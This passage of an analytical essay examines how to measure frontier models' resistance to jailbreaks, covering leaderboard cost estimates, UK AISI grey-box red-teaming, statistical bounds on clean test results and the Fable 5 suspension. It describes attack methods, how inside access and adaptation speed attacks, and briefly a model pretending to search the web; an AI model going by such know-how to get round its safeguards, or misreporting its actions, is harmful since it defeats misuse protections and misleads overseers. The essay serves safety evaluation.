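|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
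| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (statistical lower bound) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (statistical lower bound) |

The expert also outperformed random search on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 46% of the hand-built attacks were universal, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. But the expert did not seem to find new kinds of weakness. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a correlation of 0.93. A regulator can therefore use cheap random search to find where a weak model is most vulnerable.

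The results also varied by domain. Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak in biology. The older Grok 4.3 had ten there, so xAI seems to have improved its biology safeguards. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. A test limited to biology would have shown the improvement there but not the lack of improvement in the other domains.

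### What the dollar figures measure

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower figure of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain.

But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and has to be sure that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also made a more careful estimate, which is roughly:

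cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

They assume that the attacker tries each candidate jailbreak on 8 requests and tests the promising ones on about 100. They also correct for near-duplicates. Ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer real chances than ten different ideas, because all ten versions may rely on the same weakness.

On this estimate, a universal cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs $206 to find, over eight times the $24 average. Universal jailbreaks cost $102 to $164 in Grok's other vulnerable domains and $307 to $581 in Gemini's. An attacker who skips the quick screen pays much more, up to $6,200 for Gemini in the cyber domain. The ranking of the models stays the same under all these assumptions, so it is more trustworthy than any single price. All the figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

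### How the scoring can hide jailbreaks

Testers need a way to decide whether each answer counts as a successful jailbreak. FAR.AI used three automated judges to check whether an answer complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful content. An answer counted as a success only if all three judges agreed.

To test the judges, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 responses themselves. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology.

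Those misses matter because a jailbreak must reach a 75% threshold to count as universal. If the misses were spread evenly, a biological jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%. They can't be spread quite that evenly, since the same method identified ten universal biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. Still, finding no biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence than it looks, and the totals in the table are probably too low.

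Scoring errors seem a less likely explanation for the two strongest models' zeros. In the same check, reviewers read 100 randomly chosen responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same two developers. They initially marked five of the GPT-5.5 responses as jailbroken, but a second, blind review reversed all five. That left no jailbreaks among the 200 responses for the judges to have missed. The reversals also show that experts can disagree about what counts as a jailbreak.

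FAR.AI's judges don't check whether a harmful answer is correct, so an answer full of specific but wrong instructions could count as a success. OpenAI's CyberGym test avoids this problem because the model has to complete a task that a computer can check. Timm and colleagues point to recent research suggesting that jailbreaks reduce answer quality less in more capable models, so counting wrong answers as successes may be a small source of error for the newest models.

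### What UK AISI found

In each round of testing on GPT-5.6, UK AISI's experts reported the jailbreaks they found, OpenAI improved the safeguards, and the experts attacked again. Some of these jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and building exploits, and the jailbreaks did not appear to reduce its performance on public hacking benchmarks.

UK AISI had a similar result with the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI provided, including in long tasks where the model acts on its own. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem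 in the deployed system prevented UK AISI from confirming that the final version was effective.

Davies reports that the time required to jailbreak some models rose about 40-fold in six months, from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also says that attackers improve along with defenders. Jailbreak times are therefore hard to interpret as a measure of safeguards alone. If a team becomes twice as skilled while the safeguards become twice as hard to break, the time may not change.

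The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 results don't clearly continue that rise. Six hours is slightly less than seven, and "often within hours" is too vague to compare. The safeguards may have stopped getting harder to break, or attackers may have improved just as quickly. The tests may also have differed in domain, access and definition of success, so the results can't reliably show a trend.

### Why one search found nothing and another always succeeded

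These are the four searches of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards side by side:

| Search | What the testers could see | Effort | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI's fixed battery | Only the model's answers | 1,500 attacks, in the week of 13 July | At least 75% of requests in a domain | No universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI's automated search | OpenAI's own model and safeguards | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Solving CyberGym tasks with the safeguards on | Best attack at 10.0%, then 0% after fixes |
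| Four private firms | Monitor's reasoning and live classifier labels | More than a month | Prohibited output on multiple examples | OpenAI gives no count and says it fixed all findings |
| UK AISI | Monitor's reasoning, live classifier labels and exact policy wording | Several rounds, often hours per jailbreak | Universal jailbreaks, including for long cyber tasks | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |

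FAR.AI may have faced a stronger system because it tested Sol after OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. OpenAI also says Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of its earlier models.

I doubt that this accounts for most of the difference.

 

UK AISI kept finding jailbreaks after each set of fixes. FAR.AI had also tested GPT-5.5 in the week of 29 June and found no universal jailbreak in that model either, although UK AISI had earlier found one in six hours. GPT-5.5 lacked the new activation classifiers that OpenAI introduced with Sol, so FAR.AI's tests were apparently too weak to break OpenAI's models even before the fixes to Sol.

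A customer whose request fails often can't tell which safeguard stopped it. UK AISI's experts had grey-box access, which let them work out what to change. OpenAI gave UK AISI more access in earlier joint work on biological misuse. It provided versions of its models with certain safeguards removed, and it switched off some protections so that testers could examine others separately.

OpenAI gives trusted testers a view of the classifiers and the monitor so that they can find weaknesses faster than an outsider could. It stresses that real attackers don't have this view. Attackers also risk losing their accounts while they experiment. A jailbreak that took UK AISI six hours could therefore take a criminal much longer.

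The published results don't show how much longer an outsider would need to find the same jailbreak. If inside access made the search ten times faster, six hours would become 60, or about a week and a half of full-time work. That would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. If it made the search a thousand times faster, an outsider would need about three years of full-time work, and OpenAI's objection would be much stronger.

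FAR.AI's expert chose all 500 attacks in advance, spread them evenly across 23 basic strategies and didn't tailor them to any model. UK AISI's experts could change their approach after each failed attempt. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods because of their cost, but noted that they can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Some published adaptive methods need only black-box access, so an attacker without inside information can still learn from failed attempts.

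FAR.AI sent the models chat messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and didn't let them use tools or work through long tasks. Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks did work in long tasks.

Adaptation and access together probably explain more of the contrast than the fixes do, but their effects are hard to separate because UK AISI had both. A better experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same released version of a model, with one team seeing only what a customer sees and the other also seeing the classifier labels. The difference in their times would show how much faster access makes the search. Running the test before and after a round of fixes would show how much the fixes helped.

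The $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the cost of FAR.AI's random search, but another way of breaking the model could cost less. For example, if an expert charged $200 an hour and needed ten hours, the labour would cost $2,000. This isn't an estimate for a real attacker, because the ten hours assumes the speed of testers with inside access.

After 700,000 GPU hours, the best attack from OpenAI's automated search let the model solve 10.0% of CyberGym tasks with the safeguards on. Within hours, UK AISI's experts found jailbreaks that appeared to preserve the model's hacking ability. The two results aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI doesn't publish a matching CyberGym score for UK AISI's attacks. Even so, if OpenAI had relied on automated search alone, it would probably have launched Sol with serious jailbreaks that a small expert team could find.

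### GPT-6 Astra

Most of the improvement in GPT-5.6's defences came from the systems around the model. In a test without those systems, Sol resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5. For its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more work into training the model itself to refuse, and the share of requests that the model failed to refuse in the company's cyber jailbreak tests fell by about four-fifths.

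OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the improvement extends to longer interactions. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that Astra resisted them, and attacked it with the company's newest automated tools. For users it considers high-risk, OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests that could help either attackers or defenders.

Rerunning old jailbreaks is a sensible way to catch a fix that has stopped working. But it can't show how hard it is to find a new one, and a developer that trains against known attacks should expect its model to resist them. The new automated attacks are more informative, but the overview doesn't report how many succeeded or how much computing power OpenAI used.

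The overview also mentions external jailbreak testing but omits how many jailbreaks the outside testers found and how long they took. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that Astra refuses more of the attacks in its test set, but they don't show whether a team like UK AISI's would now need days or weeks instead of the hours it needed before.

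## What a test that finds nothing can show

A reader who knew about FAR.AI's clean result for GPT-5.6 Sol but not about UK AISI's jailbreaks could still have estimated how much that result ruled out.

### From failed attempts to an upper bound

Suppose that each attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that one outcome has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

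P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

After n failures and no successes, testers can ask how large p could be before such a run became implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a probability below 5%, so they solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this 95% upper bound on p the rule of three.

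If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the probability p that an attack succeeds could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 random attacks would have a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

That is the pessimistic end of the range. Someone who initially treated every value of p as equally likely would estimate about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts. That starting assumption is arbitrary, and someone who expected strong safeguards would give a lower estimate.

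Medicine has the same problem when no one in a drug trial has a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess such trials, recommends the rule of three. It also advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they included and how long they followed them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can suggest a side effect is more common than it is. A small trial with no cases produces a high bound even if the side effect is very rare. Similarly, a model that has resisted 100 attacks has an upper bound of 3% on the rate at which attacks succeed, and one that has resisted 1,000 has a bound of 0.3%, but the first model isn't necessarily ten times weaker.

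### Rare jailbreaks and large numbers of users

The public makes far more attempts than any tester can. If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of success, 1,000 tests will find a jailbreak about 1% of the time, but a million public attempts will almost certainly find one.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that 1,000 tests find a jailbreak | Chance that 1 million public attempts find one |
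|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% |

If one in 100,000 attempts produces a jailbreak, a tester would need about 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of finding one before release. An automated search might make that many attempts, but an expert team could not.

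Chance also affects the result of a single request, because a model can answer it differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without using any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each, using its most likely words. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

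Repeating each request more times changed which models looked safer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but it did so for more requests after about 1,000 answers to each. A tester who tries each request once could therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

These models ran without classifiers or account monitoring. If a customer sent OpenAI the same dangerous request 10,000 times, OpenAI would probably close the account long before the model complied. But an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model can repeat a request as often as their hardware allows.

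Angell and colleagues also found a cheaper way to measure rare failures. They alter the model's activations to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, collect answers from it, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated probability = average of (harmful? 1 or 0) × (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the unsafe version)

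Importance sampling estimates how often a model gives harmful answers by sampling from an unsafe version and adjusting for how much less likely the original model is to produce each harmful answer. For example, if 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the estimate is 0.2 ÷ 1,000, or 2 in 10,000. The method matched the results of repeatedly sampling the original model with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could measure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

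The technique requires access to the model's internals, so a black-box tester can't use it. It also measures the risk of only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that benign rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and an attacker can search for the wording most likely to get such an answer.

### Why the bound often fails

The rule of three is valid only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, and future attackers resemble the testers. None of these conditions holds for a determined attacker.

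**Attempts resemble each other.** If 1,000 attacks are variations on ten ideas, and each idea either works in all its variations or in none, the tester has in effect made ten attempts. The upper bound on the chance that a new idea works is then about 26%, rather than 0.3%. Most test sets fall between these extremes. A plain count such as "10,000 attacks tried" doesn't account for this duplication.

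Attackers learn from failed attempts, and even modest learning quickly raises their chance of success above a bound calculated from attacks that never adapt. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance per attempt, and learning doubles that chance after every 100 failures (an invented rate). The attacker then has a 96% chance of succeeding within 500 attempts, compared with 39% for someone who learns nothing.

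**Scoring misses successes.** If the judges recognise only half of the successful attacks, the true success rate, p, could be as high as 0.6% even after 1,000 apparent failures. Böhme (2018) points out in *Assurance in Software Testing* that statistical guarantees from automated tests of ordinary software cover only the kinds of failure the test can recognise, and that a test can trigger a flaw without detecting it.

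**The bound covers only the kind of attack that testers sampled.** A thousand failed chat messages don't show what an attacker could achieve over a long task with tools. More failed messages would lower the bound for chat attacks but leave the other risk unmeasured. Formal guarantees have a similar limit. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested defences with such guarantees and found that the guarantees no longer applied when attacks lacked the properties that the proofs required.

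Untried kinds of attack are probably the most serious of these problems for audits. Testers can correct for duplicates, measure the judges' errors and make some allowance for learning, but they can't calculate from a set of failed attacks how well an untried kind would work.

### How much a clean test should change a belief

A bound on p doesn't answer the question that a regulator would probably ask first, which is how likely the model is to have a universal jailbreak at all. That depends on how likely one was before the test and on the test's sensitivity. Bayes' rule combines the two:

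P(jailbreak exists | clean test) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior)]

The "prior" is the probability before the test. The formula assumes that a tester never reports a jailbreak in a model that has none, which is reasonable if someone checks the finding.

UK AISI has jailbroken every leading model that Davies discusses, so it makes sense to start with a high probability, such as 95%, that a model has a universal jailbreak. If a test finds an existing universal jailbreak 70% of the time, then among 1,000 such models, about 950 have one and the test misses it in 285 of them. The other 50 also pass. Of the 335 models that pass, 285, or 85%, can still be jailbroken. A clean result from a fairly good test therefore lowers the probability by only ten percentage points.

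| Sensitivity of the test | Probability after a clean result, prior 95% | Probability after a clean result, prior 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 47% |
| 50% | 90% | 33% |
| 70% | 85% | 23% |
| 90% | 66% | 9% |
| 99% | 16% | 1% |

If the prior probability that a safeguard can be jailbroken is 95%, a test that finds nothing lowers it to 50% if the test detects about 95% of the jailbreaks it looks for, and to 5% if it detects 99.7% of them.

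A second clean test helps if it misses jailbreaks independently of the first. Two independent tests with 70% sensitivity would both miss a jailbreak 9% of the time, and the probability that one exists would fall to 63%. If the second team used the same methods as the first, it would tend to miss the same jailbreaks, and its clean result would add little. An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore usually prefer two different methods to a longer run of one.

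Sensitivity is hard to know, and developers and testers rarely state it. Testers could measure it by running the test on a model with known jailbreaks and counting how many it finds. FAR.AI's clean result on GPT-5.5, which UK AISI had already jailbroken, resembled such a trial, but one case can't establish a rate.

What a test that finds nothing can show also depends on which probability it is meant to estimate. If an affordable test finds nothing, that does little to reduce the probability that some universal jailbreak exists. The probability that a criminal with $10,000 and a month to spend could find one is lower and more useful to know, and finding nothing in a test that imitates such an attempt can reduce it a lot.

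### Estimating what the testers missed

When testers do find jailbreaks, the pattern in what they find gives some information about how many remain. Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area with a method called capture–recapture, which also works for jailbreaks if two teams search separately.

Suppose that one team finds 20 jailbreaks, another finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found 5 of the first team's 20, so it seems to find about a quarter of what is there. If its 15 finds are a quarter of the total, the total is about 60:

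estimated total = (finds by team A × finds by team B) ÷ finds in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 5 = 60

Together, the teams have found 30 different jailbreaks (20 + 15 − 5), so about 30 remain unfound. A developer who fixed every jailbreak on both lists would have fixed about half of the total.

The estimate is unreliable when the overlap is small. With 4 shared finds it would be 75, and with 6 it would be 50. The estimate also depends on when two techniques count as the same jailbreak, since a looser definition increases the overlap and lowers the total.

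The larger problem is that some jailbreaks are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 20 easy jailbreaks, which each of two teams has a 50% chance of finding, and 100 hard ones, which each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 15, and about 5 are found by both, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 43, when there are 120. The overlap on easy jailbreaks makes the teams' coverage look better than it is. If the teams instead divide the work between them, their findings overlap little and the estimate is too high.

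For jailbreaks, the result seems more likely to be too low than too high, so it is safer to read it as a minimum. A minimum would still be informative, and OpenAI could presumably have calculated one by comparing the lists from the four private firms that attacked GPT-5.6.

A single team can make a related estimate from how often it finds each jailbreak. If it keeps finding the same few, it has probably found most of what its method can reach. If it has found most of them only once, many others probably remain. The Good–Turing estimator expresses this as:

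chance that the next attempt finds something new ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here f₁ is the number of jailbreaks that the team has found exactly once and n is the number of attempts. Suppose that 1,000 attempts reveal 12 different jailbreaks, 6 of them once and 3 twice. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new one is about 6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6%. A companion formula estimates the number still unfound as f₁² ÷ 2f₂, where f₂ is the number found exactly twice. In this example, that is 36 ÷ 6 = 6, for an estimated total of 18.

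Böhme proposes both formulas for fuzzing, which looks for flaws in software by automatically feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. His approach, developed in *STADS* (2018), treats a testing campaign like a biologist's search for new species.

If the team has found no jailbreaks, f₁ is zero and the formula gives a zero chance of finding one, which is misleadingly reassuring. Böhme avoids this by counting every distinct behaviour of the program as a species, including harmless ones. A fuzzer that has not yet crashed the program may still be finding new behaviours. The first crash would itself be a new behaviour, so the chance of a crash is no greater than the chance of seeing any new behaviour.

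Applying this to a language model would require a sensible way to count its behaviours. A programmer can count the branches of code that an input runs through, but two chatbot answers are almost never identical, so almost every answer would count as new unless testers grouped similar ones together. They might instead count the combinations of safeguards that each attempt triggers, which would require grey-box access. Böhme also notes that the statistics usually assume the attempts are independent, which is often unrealistic.

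His paper describes a company that sold a fuzzer that certifiers used in approving medical devices, some of which keep patients alive. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much remaining risk was acceptable, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience. Testers of AI systems have to make the same decision when rules call for adequate red-teaming by developers but don't define "adequate".

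### Forecasting from near misses

A failed attack can come close to succeeding. If a request produces a harmful answer once in 500 tries, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a failure, but the request is much more dangerous than one that always fails. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such near misses to predict what will happen at a larger scale.

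Researchers can measure how likely each request is to produce the harmful behaviour and track how the highest probability grows with the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests that this growth follows a regular pattern. If q is the highest probability among n requests, each tenfold increase in n should multiply −ln q by about the same factor.

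Suppose that the best of 100 requests works 0.1% of the time and the best of 1,000 works 1% of the time. Then −ln q falls from 6.9 to 4.6, about two-thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two-thirds twice more gives 2.05 for 100,000 requests, so the best of them should work about 13% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Researchers tested this forecasting method on 2024 versions of Anthropic's Claude models, using up to 100,000 generated requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Across all settings, 72% of forecasts for the single most dangerous request were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, meaning they understated the risk. A simpler statistical model's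 forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If this covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold. Most of these misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute errors were below two percentage points. The method therefore seems useful for a rough warning but too unreliable for a rule with a precise threshold.

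Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. In a smaller test with actual answers, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the best request would work in more than half of attempts.

The forecasts apply to attackers who keep drawing requests from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt, or cases in which the requests after release differ in kind from those in the test. Their method largely solves the problem of scale, letting a tester learn something about 100,000 attempts from 1,000, but it doesn't address kinds of attack that the tester hasn't tried.

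### Simulating ordinary use

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that makes much more accurate forecasts, but of a different quantity, the share of a new model's answers that will break the rules after release. The company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's final answer, and has the new model write a replacement. It then uses another model to look for violations, and the share of replacements that break the rules is the forecast.

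OpenAI checked forecasts of 20 kinds of bad behaviour for several models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The GPT-5.6 system card reports a median error of 1.2, but that measures how well the simulation reproduced the known behaviour of GPT-5.5, a model already in use, rather than how well it forecast a new model's behaviour.

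*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. That forecast was for how often the model would use a browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, and most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real systems. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was more useful when rates changed. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

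Outside auditors can do a version of this without OpenAI's private data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, only a little better than chance.

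None of this accuracy carries over to determined attackers, for several reasons.

The first is rarity. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. With about 700,000 sampled messages, Williams and colleagues could expect to notice a new type of misbehaviour only if its rate was above roughly 1 in 35,000. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. If a criminal used a jailbreak to get 500 harmful answers in a month when the model wrote a billion, the rate would be one in two million. That is far too low to affect the forecast, but the 500 answers might be enough for a serious cyberattack.

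Also, any attacks in past conversations were aimed at the old model. An attacker who faces new safeguards will try something else, but the simulation replays the old attempt, generates one answer and stops, so it can't show what the attacker would do after a refusal. The ChatGPT study didn't include conversations with file attachments, or traffic from Codex (OpenAI's coding product) or the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models. These seem likely places to attempt a long cyberattack.

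An average over ordinary users doesn't measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, because an attacker chooses which conversation to have. A model can be harmless in 99.999% of conversations and still be easy to jailbreak. OpenAI itself says that the forecasting method complements red-teaming and doesn't replace it. A favorable forecast in a pre-release risk assessment is evidence about accidents and casual misuse, and an auditor shouldn't accept it as evidence that the safeguards withstand attack.

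### A minimum level of effort

A test that finds no jailbreaks supports a lower bound on the effort that a particular kind of attacker needs. If n independent attempts have all failed, the chance p that an attempt succeeds is probably no higher than 3/n, so an attacker using the same methods would need at least n/3 attempts on average. After 1,000 failures, that is about 333 attempts. Multiplying this number by the price of an attempt gives the attacker's minimum average cost.

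The $14,000 figure in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is a lower bound of this general type.

Even if a test establishes a minimum for the average number of attempts a jailbreak takes, some attackers will need far fewer. If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, about one attacker in ten would succeed within 35 attempts. If hundreds of people are trying, the developer should worry about how soon the luckiest one succeeds, which could be almost immediately.

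The same reasoning applies to hours of expert labour. If a team searches for 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and experts find them at a steady average rate, similar experts probably need at least 1,000 hours on average to find one. But a hundred people who each spend 30 hours may all try the same obvious ideas, so their failure shows little about what one person would find in the 500th hour. The thousands of hours of red-teaming on Fable 5 are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers divided them.

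The bound is meaningful only if the tester states who was attacking, what they could see, how long they tried and what would have counted as success. Suppose five experts who see only what a customer sees spend 600 hours looking for a technique that works on at least half of a given list of cyber requests, and find none. It is reasonable to conclude that similar experts would need about 200 hours or more on average to find one. The result doesn't support that estimate for attackers who can see the classifier's decisions, or for a narrow jailbreak that unlocks only one of the requests.

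The bound also goes out of date. If someone publishes a new technique or the developer loosens a classifier, the effort required for a jailbreak could fall from 200 hours to a few minutes, and the testers would have to repeat their attacks to find out.

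## How serious a jailbreak is and who decides: the Fable 5 suspension

Thousands of hours of red-teaming had given Anthropic some evidence that a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 would be hard to find. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led to the model being taken offline in June 2026 was narrow and gave attackers nothing new, but the US government thought it was serious enough to justify export controls. Nobody had agreed beforehand on how to measure how serious a jailbreak is or who should make the final decision.

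### What testers found before the launch

According to Anthropic, no government, private or in-house team that attacked Fable 5 before its launch found a universal jailbreak, and its safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. The company had moved people from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 in reporting that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, UK AISI had extended it to longer tasks in which the model takes many steps by itself. CNAS doesn't say how wide a range of requests the jailbreak unlocked, so it may not have met Anthropic's definition of universal. If it worked on most kinds of cyber request, Anthropic's claim that testers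 found no universal jailbreak depends on a rather strict definition.

When Anthropic released the model, it said it expected people to get past some of the safeguards. It was relying on defence in depth to make narrow jailbreaks of little use to attackers and universal ones hard to find.

### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 launched on Tuesday 9 June. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers then tested the model and found a jailbreak that they believed gave access to information useful in a cyberattack. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was a partner in its Project Glasswing, told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Project Glasswing gives vetted organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models so that they can repair their software.

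On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. It is unclear whether Amazon was testing on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

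There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving a technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered many of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

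### The government's reasons

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the fullest public defence of the controls. According to Nolan, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the government imposed the controls reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

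These claims come from one side of the dispute. If Anthropic really had only 90 minutes, the choice Sacks describes was also less generous than it sounds, because the company later took about two weeks to develop and test a fix. It might have built a cruder block sooner, but probably not in an afternoon.

We Got This Covered, citing Politico, adds that a senior White House official said the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. That would show that the technique worked, which Anthropic didn't really contest, but not how much it helped an attacker.

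The better argument for the government concerns the capabilities of the model behind the safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic itself considered Mythos's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. If only safeguards keep the public from using such skills, a gap that one company finds within two days is worrying even if the first result is minor, because somebody else might use the same gap to get something more serious.

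The jailbreak doesn't fully explain the order, however. The order covered Mythos 5, which was never open to the public. It also singled out foreigners, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well.

Concern about foreign access fits these details better. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The article relies on one unnamed source, and Anthropic says officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had already approved, and officials suspected one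 of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China.

Politics may also have influenced the suspension. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military use of its models. Senator Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, questioned whether objective national security concerns were driving the decision. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier dispute. If the government had several motives, the suspension is poor evidence of how serious it thought the jailbreak was.

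### Whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new

In its first statement, on 12 June, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities (software flaws an attacker might use). On 30 June the company added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw, a detail it had left out of the first statement.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried on the exploit could reproduce the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. On this evidence, the demonstration gave an attacker no capability that less capable models didn't already provide.

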